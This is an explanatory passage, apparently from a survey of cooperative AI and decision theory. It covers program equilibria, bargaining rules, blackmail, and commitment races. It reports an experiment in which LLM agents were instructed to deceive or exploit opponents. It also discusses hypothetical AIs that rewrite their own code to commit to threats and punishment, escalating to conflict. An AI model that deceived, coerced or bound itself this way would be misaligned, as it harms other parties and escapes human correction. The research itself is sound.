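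In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play each other in matches of ten stages. At each stage, both agents submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game and could read each other's code. From the second stage on, the agents could study the opponent's previous program before submitting a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing ten times and gave the agents one of three instructions: maximise your score, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or maximise it using deception where that helps.

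The agents played either the iterated prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of their colour. All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not do much better than those opponents.

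The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat that respond to earlier moves. This is sensible in a ten-round game, but much of the cooperation could then have come from ordinary repetition. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether language models would find something like FairBot for a single-round game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier experiment in which learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to settle on cooperation.

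Finally, they used the average scores to simulate a population that began with equal shares of the three types, and types that scored above average grew. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these results as approximate program equilibria. However, they compared only three instructions given to one model, and in a true program equilibrium no player could score higher by switching to any other program.

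## When agents want different cooperative outcomes

Programs that read each other's code can enforce almost any bargain between them, but they still have to choose the same one. Vladimir Slepnev, who found the proof that two FairBots cooperate, complained on LessWrong in 2010 that people kept confusing enforcing a bargain with choosing one. He argued that a better way to enforce bargains doesn't help agents choose a fair one.

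According to Slepnev, there were only two kinds of game for which the LessWrong community could design agents that cooperate, share the gains fairly and punish defectors. One was symmetric games, in which the players could swap places without changing the game. Agents in these games can pick the best correlated equilibrium that treats them alike. In the format game, for example, Row prefers A by as much as Column prefers B, so they can toss a shared coin to choose between A and B and average 1.5 points each.

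The other was the game with transferable utility, in which players can pass payoffs to each other, as they can with money they value equally. Suppose we change the format game so that Row gets 4 and Column gets 1 if both use A, while each gets 2 if both use B. If the programs can transfer points, they should use A, which has the larger total, and divide the 5 points. Slepnev would divide them by the Shapley value, which is the average amount a player adds to the group across every order in which the players could join. Neither program can get anything alone, so each ends up with 2.5, and Row gives Column 1.5.

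Without payments, Row still wants A and Column still wants B, but a coin toss is no longer the obvious compromise because they stand to gain different amounts. Slepnev knew of no accepted answer for games like this.

Slepnev concluded that a decision theory that played every game well would also single out a fair outcome for every game, because when two agents with the same theory play such a game, it must have some outcome. Game theorists had proposed many rules for choosing a fair outcome, each with its own axioms, and hadn't agreed on one. Slepnev thought a theory for single agents was very unlikely to succeed where they had failed.

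He also suspected that some games have no definite answer because their descriptions leave out too much. He mentioned the economist Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, in which two players take turns proposing how to split a sum, and lose from delay. Suppose they are splitting $10. If each round of delay costs both players 10% of the value, the first proposer gets $5.26. If it costs the second player 20% and the first player still 10%, the first proposer gets $7.14. Someone who knows only that there is $10 to divide can't work out either figure.

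Another commenter asked what was wrong with the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. This rule requires a disagreement point, the payoffs the players receive if they don't reach an agreement. Slepnev asked how to choose this point in a game with several equilibria. The commenter referred him to a 1953 paper in which Nash had the players choose threats that determine the disagreement point. Slepnev conceded that he was wrong and said his textbook had left this out.

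He still had doubts after reading a later paper by Piero Tedeschi on bargaining over correlated equilibria. Its reasoning seemed plausible to him, but the players could never reach its disagreement point. He didn't know how to interpret that, or whether a disagreement point has to be fair to the players. He also tried to turn Nash's 1953 method into a kind of utility maximisation that a single agent could carry out, but reported that he had not yet succeeded.

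### Two rules for the same bargain

Suppose two agents, X and Y, can reach any pair of payoffs on the line

*y* = 10 − *x*/2, with *x* between 0 and 10,

or anything below it, and get 0 each if they fail to agree. Every point on the line is Pareto-optimal, because X can gain only if Y loses.

Under Nash's rule, the agents should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is *x*(10 − *x*/2), which is largest when *x* is 10, so X gets 10 and Y gets 5.

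In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, that each agent's gain should be the same fraction of the largest gain available to it. X and Y could each have gained at most 10, so their payoffs should be equal. Solving *x* = 10 − *x*/2 gives about 6.67 each.

X prefers Nash's rule and Y prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and each can give a principled defence of its choice. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) lists the axioms that game theorists use to justify the two rules. Both rules always pick a Pareto-optimal outcome, leave nobody worse off than at the disagreement point, treat the players alike and give the same result whatever units measure each player's utility. They differ in how the chosen outcome changes when the set of possible outcomes changes.

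To see the case for Nash's rule, suppose the line originally continued until *x* was 20 and *y* was 0. Both rules would then choose (10, 5). Now suppose a law forbids every outcome that gives X more than 10. Neither rule had chosen any of those outcomes, and Nash's rule still selects (10, 5). But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives X only 6.67, because the most X could get has halved.

A different change favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Suppose the frontier originally bent sharply downwards at (6.67, 6.67) and ended at (10, 0), so that both rules selected the bend. An invention then adds the missing outcomes up to (10, 5). It removes no options, and each agent's highest possible payoff is still 10. Yet Y's payoff falls from 6.67 to 5 under Nash's rule, while it stays at 6.67 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

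Treutlein prefers Nash's rule for the distant civilisations that Oesterheld wrote about. They can't communicate, so they need a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to pick it independently. Multiplying gains is simple, and as the risk that talks break down approaches zero, Rubinstein's haggling model leads to the same answer. Treutlein also found over ten times as many papers on Google Scholar about non-cooperative models of Nash's solution as about non-cooperative models of its rival, but admits that Nash's fame and earlier publication may explain this.

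Treutlein also argues from a case in which three players share a surplus of 1 unit and two of them have the same utility function. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, this pair gets half of the surplus. Under Nash's rule, it gets two thirds, as it would if all three players had separate goals and took equal shares. Treutlein finds the second result fairer. But if the players are programs, Nash's rule gives an agent a reason to split itself into two agents with the same goal.

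### What happens if there is no deal

Both rules depend on the disagreement point, which gives agents a reason to manipulate it. Suppose that without bargaining, X and Y would play an equilibrium in which X gets 8 and Y gets 5.5. With that as the disagreement point, Nash's rule gives X 8.5 and Y 5.75. But suppose Y can threaten to do something that would leave X with 0 and Y with 5, and X has no threat of its own. With (0, 5) as the disagreement point, Nash's rule gives X only 5 and Y 7.5. Y gains from the threat even though carrying it out would leave Y worse off than the equilibrium, and X gets less than it would have without bargaining.

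Treutlein shows that Nash's 1953 method can have this result. He thinks coercion shouldn't matter among civilisations that can't interact, but he can't rule out that it does, because bargaining theory is relevant to them only as a guide to what others will expect. He leaves the choice of disagreement point open.

Oesterheld suggested rescaling everyone's utility function to have the same variance and then maximising the sum, which requires no disagreement point. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than no deal. In his example, two players get 0 each if both act selfishly. Their utilities have the same variance, so rescaling favours neither. The highest sum comes from an outcome in which one player loses 1 and the other gains 3, so the first player would do better to refuse the compromise.

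Agents that are willing to compromise still lose something if they do so on different terms. Suppose each of two agents can produce a payoff of *a* for itself and *b* for the other, as long as *a*² + *b*² = 1. Each ends up with a total of about 1.41 if both weight the two payoffs equally, but only about 1.34 if each gives its own payoff twice the weight of the other's. Treutlein proves more generally that when agents contribute separately to each other's payoffs and their options vary smoothly, they reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum.

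The loss in this example is small because each agent still benefits from whatever the other does. X and Y, by contrast, lose everything if their demands are incompatible. If X demands the 10 it would get under Nash's rule, at most 5 remains for Y, so both get 0 if Y demands the 6.67 it would get under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

### Whether a shared decision theory would settle it

Suppose X and Y must state their demands simultaneously, and each considers only the two rules. If X demands 6.67, it gets 6.67 whichever rule Y uses. If X demands 10, it gets 10 when Y asks for only 5, and nothing otherwise. So X should demand 10 if it thinks Y is more than two-thirds likely to use Nash's rule. Likewise, Y should demand 6.67 if it thinks X is more than three-quarters likely to use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If each is that confident that the other will accept the smaller amount, both get nothing,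 as in the format game.

This calculation is the same under all four decision theories if the agents' choices are unrelated. FDT agents that know they share a procedure can count on choosing the same rule, but FDT doesn't determine which one. X does better if both use Nash's rule, and Y does better if both use the other rule.

An updateless agent might try to choose a rule before it knows whether it will be X or Y. With an even chance of being either, it would expect a payoff of 7.5 from Nash's rule and 6.67 from the other. This reasoning works for one agent that could end up in either position with the same goals. If X and Y have wanted different things from the start, X has no reason to count Y's payoff as its own, and averaging the two payoffs requires a common unit, which the payoffs don't have.

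In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure. Two agents that try to follow FDT may still model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or approximate ideal reasoning in different ways. Each difference weakens the link between their choices, so an agent can't infer from its own fair demand and their shared theory alone that the other will also make a fair demand.

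He also distinguishes bargaining from the prisoner's dilemma. Players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can usually agree on the outcome they want to reach together and only need a way to trust each other, which more capable agents may well find. In a bargaining problem, the other agent wants a different outcome, and it may become more capable too.

The opposing view is that capable agents will converge on the same way of bargaining. On most problems, better reasoners tend to adopt the methods that work best. If one way of bargaining works best, capable agents should find it, expect each other to find it, and make compatible demands. A commenter under DiGiovanni's post gave further reasons for optimism, which apply even if agents use different procedures. An agent might read the other's source code and see that it will refuse a greedy demand, or know from experience that most agents accept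 only roughly fair divisions.

DiGiovanni replies that the best way to bargain depends on whom an agent bargains with. Agents that have dealt with different partners, or that start with different expectations about them, may still bargain differently after becoming very capable. They may also face important bargains before they are capable enough to have converged on one way of bargaining. Reading a partner's source code gives an agent a reason to moderate its demand if it sees a firm refusal, but a similar reason to accept a greedy demand if it sees that the demand is firm.

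Fair demands are safer than greedy ones because more kinds of agent accept them, so he doesn't predict that greedy demands will be common. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but denies that their being smart is enough to make us confident of this. The optimists' argument is also weaker for choosing between X's rule and Y's than for ruling out a demand that nobody could call fair, since both rules treat the players alike and have respectable axioms.

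### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when developers separately train agents on different ideas of fairness. They define a welfare function as a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for the players together. Normative disagreement occurs when developers have trained their agents on welfare functions that give different outcomes the highest score.

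Not every quarrel about an outcome counts as a reasonable one. Suppose the two possible equilibria pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player would prefer the second equilibrium, but no impartial welfare function selects it. In the changed format game, where both using A pays (4, 1) and both using B pays (2, 2), Stastny and colleagues find a respectable principle for each of three outcomes:

- the highest total, if both use A;
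- the best result for the worse-off player, if both use B;
- the highest product of payoffs, if a shared coin decides, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5.

The first two principles also depend on how we measure utility. For X and Y, the total is highest at (10, 5), and the worse-off agent's payoff is highest at (6.67, 6.67). If we measured X's utility in units four times as large, its maximum payoff would be 2.5. Maximizing the total would then give X nothing, while maximizing the worse-off agent's payoff would give X its maximum. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would select the same outcomes as before.

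Stastny and colleagues tested agents in a repeated version of the changed format game and in a version of the Coin Game where the outcome with the largest total payoff benefits one player more than the other. They compared these with the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. One of their learning methods trains an agent to maximise a chosen welfare function and to punish partners who depart from the cooperative policy. Another method, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function. Under LOLA, each agent takes into account how its behaviour affects what the other learns.

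In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated when they met. In the two asymmetric games, agents did slightly worse with agents from other runs than with their training partners when both had the same welfare function, and much worse when their welfare functions differed. LOLA agents had the same problem, because separate training runs settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the asymmetric Coin Game, agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

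Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If an agent noticed that its partner was following a different one, it drew again at random from its own set before considering punishment. In the repeated format game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

Flexibility put agents at a disadvantage against less flexible partners. If Row accepts either A or B and Column accepts only B, they end up using B, and Row gets 2 points a round instead of 4. Developers who foresee this have a reason to make their agents less flexible, which brings back the original problem. These were small games in which the agents knew each other's payoffs, so the results are weak evidence of how often more capable systems would clash. But they show that agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without learning to agree on a bargain.

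### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

If agents refused every deal they considered unfair, two agents that honestly disagreed about fairness would get nothing. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looked for a less wasteful policy. He imagined two programs that can read each other's source code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 points each by always cooperating and 8 each by always defecting, and they may disagree about which of the outcomes better than mutual defection is fair.

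His principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other agent also does worse than it would in the bargain you consider fair. X thinks Y deserves 5, and Y thinks X deserves 6.67, so both could accept 6.6 for X and 4.9 for Y. This wastes some of what they could have had, but both get far more than 0, and neither gains by insisting on its own idea of fairness.

A commenter suggested giving each agent exactly what the other thinks it deserves, which here is 6.67 for X and 5 for Y. That wastes slightly less than Yudkowsky's version, but an agent then loses nothing by claiming too much. Yudkowsky's version includes a small penalty for this reason.

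When a game has no intermediate outcome, an agent can randomise instead. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide a sum, and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an article on a website that explains mathematics and decision theory, considers an EDT responder offered $1 out of $10. The responder has already seen the offer, so its answer can't be evidence about which offer it will receive. It therefore accepts, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. An LDT agent also considers that the proposer may have predicted its answer.

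Yudkowsky later applied his idea to this game. Suppose there are 12 chips to divide and the responder considers 6 each to be fair. If the proposer offers 5 and keeps 7, the responder accepts with a probability just under 6/7. The proposer then averages just under 7 × 6/7 = 6 chips, slightly less than it would have got from a fair offer. For any offer below 6, the probability of accepting should be just below 6 divided by what the proposer would keep:

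| Offered to responder | Kept by proposer | Chance of accepting, just under | Proposer's average, just under | Responder's average, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 86% | 6 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 75% | 6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 60% | 6 | 1.2 |

Yudkowsky would make the margin a little wider for worse offers, so that the proposer does worse the more it takes. A responder who refused everything below 6 would also remove the incentive to make unfair offers, but would get nothing from a proposer who honestly thought that 5 was fair. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* uses the same formula in its example of refusing $4 out of $10 with a probability of 17%. On Arbital's account, the refusal earns a reputation for acting rationally under a systematic theory, whereas economists might regard it as useful irrationality that earns a reputation for toughness.

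The responder has to decide that 6 chips is its fair share before it can apply the formula. If it thought it deserved 7, it would refuse an even split one time in six. In Yudkowsky's version of the story, children earn the chips by solving a puzzle together. Sometimes one child has to work much harder than the other, and they no longer know what an equal share would be. They refuse each other's offers less often as they come to agree on this.

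With X and Y, the rule reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If X proposes (10, 5), Y accepts with a probability just under two thirds, because it thinks X deserves only 6.67. The deal therefore fails slightly more than a third of the time. If Y proposes (6.67, 6.67), X accepts with a probability just under three quarters, because it thinks Y deserves only 5. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later attempt to formalise Yudkowsky's idea, makes explicit that the outcome depends on what each player considers fair. It describes each player by a utility function and a "fair set" of outcomes in which the player doesn't feel exploited.

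The responder also has to know how much the proposer values each outcome to calculate an acceptance probability that makes unfair offers unprofitable. And the rule deters only proposers who adjust to it. Against the rock that always demands $9 out of $10, the responder accepts just under 5/9 of the time and averages about $0.56, when it could get $1 every time by always accepting. The loss is worthwhile if someone predicts how the responder will treat such rocks and uses that prediction to decide whether it will face them.

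DiGiovanni makes this point about fair bargaining policies in general. An agent that commits to a fair policy expects others to adapt to it, but refuses to adapt to them because it fears being exploited. Others may reason the same way and make large demands without looking at its policy.

He also objects to a variant in which disagreeing agents keep making counteroffers that are worse for themselves and no better for the other, until they meet at a wasteful compromise. Suppose one agent, Clippy, is confident that the other, Friendly, will back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a fight and may demand more, so Clippy prefers not to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to convince Clippy of what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

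### Haggling without an agreed rule

Agents that meet repeatedly might reach a bargain without a concept of fairness. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes a learning algorithm that might do this, based on an idea by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy. In infra-Bayesianism, which she helped to develop, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world without assigning probabilities to the rest.

The agents play the same game forever, and each knows its own payoffs but not necessarily the other's. Each starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the other will behave, and with a prior over them. The lists and priors can differ. Each agent then repeats these steps:

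1. Discard every hypothesis that its observations have refuted.
2. From the rest, find those that promise the highest payoff, and pick one at random according to the prior.
3. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until an observation refutes it.

The list always includes the hypothesis that anything might happen, so an agent never runs out of hypotheses. The agents must also be able to recover from failed experiments, so the argument excludes hypotheses that contain traps, such as an opponent who follows Grim.

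In the original format game, Row's most hopeful hypothesis is that Column will always use A, which would give Row 2 points a round. Column's is that Row will always use B. Acting on these hypotheses, they choose different formats in the first round, and each discards its hypothesis. Row might next suppose that Column will use A four times out of five, for an average of 1.8 points, and Column might suppose something similar about B. They keep lowering their demands until the demands are compatible, for example when both expect an average of 1.5 points from alternating between the formats.

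The agents still have to start alternating at the same time. The proposed solution uses "password" hypotheses, which predict that the other agent will join a cooperative pattern after the first agent plays a particular sequence of moves. If both agents have enough of these hypotheses, with passwords of different lengths, they should eventually finish a password at the same time.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves one part of this. If one of an agent's hypotheses is true, then as the agent becomes more patient, its payoff becomes at least as high as that hypothesis guarantees. The post only conjectures that when two such agents bargain, they will end up either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or at one where one agent gets only what it can guarantee itself and the other plays a best response. Kosoy wrote in a review of the post that the argument for convergence was still informal, without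 even a rigorous conjecture.

The expected results are worse with three players. Two may commit to a deal that excludes the third, even though all three would have done better on average if no pair made such a deal. In another example, bargaining stops before reaching a Pareto-optimal outcome because two players are already getting what they currently demand.

If the conjecture holds, agents wouldn't need to agree on Nash's rule or any other, because their priors would determine the bargain. An agent with many ambitious hypotheses lowers its demands slowly, so it tends to get a better deal from a partner that runs out of ambitious hypotheses sooner. A designer would then have a reason to build a more stubborn agent. Two very stubborn agents would still reach a deal eventually, but the theory gives the delay almost no weight because it assumes agents are very patient.

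### One machine for two parties

Two parties can also avoid a clash between their agents by building one agent to act for both. The economist John Harsanyi argued that such an agent should maximise a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that this is generally not Pareto-optimal when the parties have different beliefs.

In his example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot's camera will show the cake tinted either red or green. Alice thinks red is 90% likely, Bob thinks green is 90% likely, and each knows what the other thinks.

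Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. But suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet between them. Critch proves that no robot with fixed weights can follow it. With equal weights, for example, the robot always splits the cake.

His theorem describes every Pareto-optimal policy in this setting. The robot must evaluate each action for each party using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, their weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, or 90% and 10%. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it.

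The calculation looks like Bayes' rule, but it changes whose interests the robot serves as well as whose predictions it trusts. After three independent observations like this one, all in Alice's favour, her weight would be 729 times Bob's. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and Harsanyi's formula is correct.

Both parties gain only by their own estimates. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each gets the cake half the time and averages 15, less than the 20 each would get by always splitting it. Critch assumes they have already learned everything they can from each other's opinions and still disagree. He calls this assumption critical, and admits it is unrealistic if Bob has made observations that Alice knows she lacks. She might then offer him more weight in exchange for his information.

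The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A robot that ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal too, so Alice and Bob still have to bargain over how much weight each gets at the start. Critch notes that Alice may then have an incentive to exaggerate how well she would do without a deal.

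## When each agent tries to commit first

When two agents bargain without an agreed rule, each can gain by committing to a demand before the other does. A commitment is anything that fixes in advance what an agent will do, such as a change to its own code that it can't undo. UDT agents are always committed in this sense, because they follow whatever policy looked best before they observed anything.

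### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

The mechanical blackmail problem shows what an agent can gain this way. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to lose $1,000,000, so she runs the program only if she predicts the agent will pay.

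A CDT or EDT agent that finds the program running will pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer predicts this and runs the program. A UDT agent instead compares the policies of paying and refusing. As with the blackmailer who wanted $1, the better policy depends on how often she threatens people who would refuse. If she always recognises a payer but mistakes a refuser for one with probability *e*, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is therefore better if *e* is below 0.1%.

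Soares and Fallenstein describe an earlier version with larger sums, in which a computer virus will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. They note that CDT recommends paying once the virus has been released, but also recommends building agents that refuse to pay. They also argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing among policies, because it can always choose the policy of doing whatever looks best after observing the situation. An agent that decides only after observing can't likewise imitate an agent whose policy is to refuse.

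This argument works because the blackmailer follows a fixed rule that takes the agent's policy into account. Suppose instead that she has committed to running the program whatever she predicts. She and the victim then each lose $1,000,000 whenever the victim refuses. Her commitment is profitable only if more than 99.9% of her victims give in, but if she expects that many to do so, she has a reason to make it. Each side's commitment can work while the other is still deciding whom to threaten or whether to pay, but neither works if both have already committed.

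### Naming numbers

Soares and Fallenstein take a simpler example from Vladimir Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

A human plays this game against an agent that can simulate her completely. She doesn't know exactly how the agent works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, and that is enough for her to write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would get it nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better predictions can harm an agent. Their agent even follows a version of UDT, which searches for proofs of what would happen under each of its policies. It can prove that the human writes 9, and given that, writing 1 is the best it can do.

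The agent would do better if it had committed to a number and the human knew this. If it always wrote 5, she would write 5 too, and if it always wrote 9, she would write 1. But she can commit as well. Here are the payoffs for three simple policies, with the row player's first:

| | Other always writes 9 | Other always writes 5 | Other responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always write 9** | $0, $0 | $0, $0 | $9, $1 |
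| **Always write 5** | $0, $0 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 |
| **Respond** | $1, $9 | $5, $5 | undefined |

The last entry is undefined because each responder needs the other's number before it can choose its own. Suppose two responders somehow settle on 5 each, and each player can only respond or commit to 9. Let *c* be the probability that the other player has committed. Committing is worth 9 − 9*c* and responding is worth 5 − 4*c*, so committing is better if *c* is below 80%.

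In the equilibrium where both players are equally likely to commit, each commits 80% of the time. Both commit and get nothing in 64% of games, and each player averages $1.80 per game. They would get $5 each if neither could commit.

### Demski's argument against UDT

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Abram Demski argues that UDT has no good way to deal with this situation. A UDT agent picks its policy before using any information, so it does best if other agents learn its policy and adapt to it. Demski calls this moving first in logical time. An agent moves earlier in logical time if others take its decision into account when making theirs. The human who writes 9 moves first in this sense, even if she writes her number down last. Demski adds that the agent really wants the option to move first, since an agent that decides early can always decide to wait.

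Committing first helps against agents that update on what they learn. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but they crash if neither does. A UDT agent can commit to driving straight, and an opponent that knows this and chooses its best response will swerve. The UDT agent can also commit to ignoring bullies, so that such an opponent has no reason to bully it.

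Two UDT agents can't both move first. Each would like to know how the other's policy depends on its own, but has to choose its policy without updating on what it finds out. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision" and compares it to two people trying to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Agents that follow other theories may also have to choose at the same time, but they can at least use past experience to guess what the other will do.

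The agents also have to make a more complicated decision in less time. In the number game, a player can choose from 11 actions, but there are 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, policies that assign a reply to each number the other player might write.

A UDT agent can coordinate with copies of itself because they all start from the same prior. Demski sees no good reason to assume that different agents share a prior. People's beliefs agree fairly well in practice, but only because people have spent a long time learning about the same world. If they set aside everything they have learned, they lose that reason for agreement. Demski thinks this is a problem for moral theories that ask everyone to reason from behind a veil of ignorance, as though they didn't know their own position in society, because someone behind one veil can't tell what veil everyone else is behind.

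In the number game, suppose each agent's prior gives a 90% chance that the other will respond and a 10% chance that it has committed to 9. Committing is then worth $8.10 and responding is worth $4.60, so both agents commit to 9 and get nothing. Each followed the best policy according to its prior, but both priors were wrong about the other agent.

Demski's last premise is that agents seem to need learning to find an equilibrium. Most accounts of how players reach one assume that they repeat the game, in reality or in their imagination, until they know what to expect from each other. An agent that doesn't update can't learn this way. Demski has seen ways to reach equilibrium without learning, but they strike him as artificial. The agents in *Reflective Oracles*, for example, do so in a single round only because they share an oracle. Learning doesn't fully solve the problem, because repeated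 games have many bad equilibria.

Demski says he is conveying intuitions and that his argument is far from a proof. The weakest step seems to be the one from wanting to decide early to actually doing so. A UDT agent can choose the policy of waiting to see what the other agent does, and in the number game it will do this if its prior makes a clash likely enough. The argument therefore shows that UDT does nothing to stop agents from racing to commit if their priors favour it, but not that UDT agents always race.

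### Thinking as a kind of updating

Demski connects this problem to another difficulty for UDT. A program's output is a logical fact, so an agent that has the code can in principle work it out just by thinking. If the agent started out unsure, the result is new information, much like an observation. An agent that avoids updating therefore has to choose its policy before it has thought very much.

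One version of UDT gives the agent a short, fixed time to choose a policy, which may be to think longer before doing anything else. This works only if the agent's early beliefs are good enough for it to recognize that they are unreliable. Logical induction, the best theory Demski knows of for assigning probabilities to logical facts, guarantees essentially nothing about beliefs formed in a short time.

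He still thinks agents should choose policies in advance when they are uncertain about ordinary facts, such as how a coin landed. He doesn't think this makes sense for logical facts, but he is uncomfortable treating the two so differently. He suggests that agents might learn to be updateless by starting without a fixed prior and learning from experience how to get the results UDT was meant to deliver. Two agents that had learned about the same world might then choose compatible policies, though he says it is unclear whether this would help them coordinate.

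### Crashing into a former strategist

A commenter on the post argued that thinking more doesn't make an agent exploitable. Suppose a UDT agent swerves for madmen, who never swerve, and a clever opponent turns itself into a madman to take advantage of this. The agent's decision then affects both the outcome of the game and the opponent's earlier reasoning. If the agent is known to crash into madmen who used to be clever, clever opponents have no reason to become madmen. The same reasoning supports refusing to pay the blackmailer.

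The commenter then wrote a precise version of UDT, which takes the action for which it can prove the highest guaranteed payoff. In Chicken, this agent swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. Another commenter said that they would drive straight against it. The agent has far more computing power than a human, so it would simulate them, see that they wouldn't swerve, and swerve itself. The first commenter agreed that a human could win this way by assuming that the agent's proof system is consistent. The agent can't prove that its own system is consistent, so the human can in one respect predict the agent better than it can predict itself.

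The agent therefore doesn't do what the informal argument recommends. To do so, it would need what the second commenter called logical updatelessness. Even after proving that its opponent will drive straight, it would have to choose as though its choice could still affect that fact. According to the commenter, nobody knows how to build an agent that does this in general. The commenter also pointed out that thinking more can make an agent too hard to predict, so it may miss opportunities to cooperate.

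Another commenter argued that UDT isn't well defined when the environment contains a second agent that fully simulates the first, because the first agent's prior would then have to describe something bigger than the agent itself. This is close to the grain of truth problem. Slepnev repeated that games have no best player, but he thought that UDT solves part of the problem and that researchers should try to solve more of it. He asked for a simple, precise test problem for each of Demski's points.

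Another commenter suggested that an advanced agent should look for flaws in the decision theories it has before putting much computation into any of them, because other agents might exploit those flaws. One such flaw is being slow to make necessary commitments. The suggestion seems sensible for an agent on its own, but an agent that spends a long time on philosophy commits late, and other agents may commit first.

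### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the same danger for a wider class of agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. They ignore, for example, whether someone created their present options by behaving maliciously. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they threaten others whom they expect to give in without retaliating. An agent that commits first can therefore control much of what later ones do.

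Concern for reputation often prevents this. Even an agent of this kind will refuse to give a school bully its lunch money if giving in would invite more bullying. But if the stakes are high enough, avoiding harm now can matter more than discouraging later threats.

Kokotajlo gives an example in which nobody sets out to exploit anyone. Two AIs think about game theory, then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand for more than Nash's bargaining rule allows as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. They meet many years later and find themselves committed to all-out war. X and Y, who disagreed about the same two rules, got nothing if their demands were incompatible. Agents that have also committed to punishing each other can end up much worse off than that.

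Kokotajlo argues that even AIs this capable might choose bad commitments, because they have a reason to commit before they know enough to choose well. All of them would benefit if they all learned more first, but each can gain by committing a little sooner than the others.

Kokotajlo gives reasons why threats and costly fights, which are fairly rare in human society, might be more common among AIs. AIs could make devastating commitments just by changing their code, whereas people can seldom bind themselves for life. AIs may also find it easier to make their threats credible, and some may be harder to retaliate against. Reputation may restrain them less, particularly if they don't expect to meet many other powerful agents. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially under anarchy.

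These reasons to take the problem seriously don't establish how likely such a clash is. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that it would be a big problem, and described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held. He later added that they had held up so far, and that as of September 2020 he considered the problem one of the most important things to think about. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that.

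*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, can resist another agent's influence by not simulating that agent until after making its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the solution might work for the more limited purpose of stopping a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. In the number game, an opponent who writes 9 can't induce an agent that refuses to look to write 1, but if both players refuse to look, both may write 9.

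### Commitments that depend on the other's commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, published a research agenda on this subject in April 2026. The agenda begins with conditional commitments, in which an agent's action depends on what the other has committed to, as CliqueBot's does. In the number game, a player could commit to writing 5 if the other has made the same commitment, and 9 otherwise. If both do this, they get $5 each. A player that switches to any other policy gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch.

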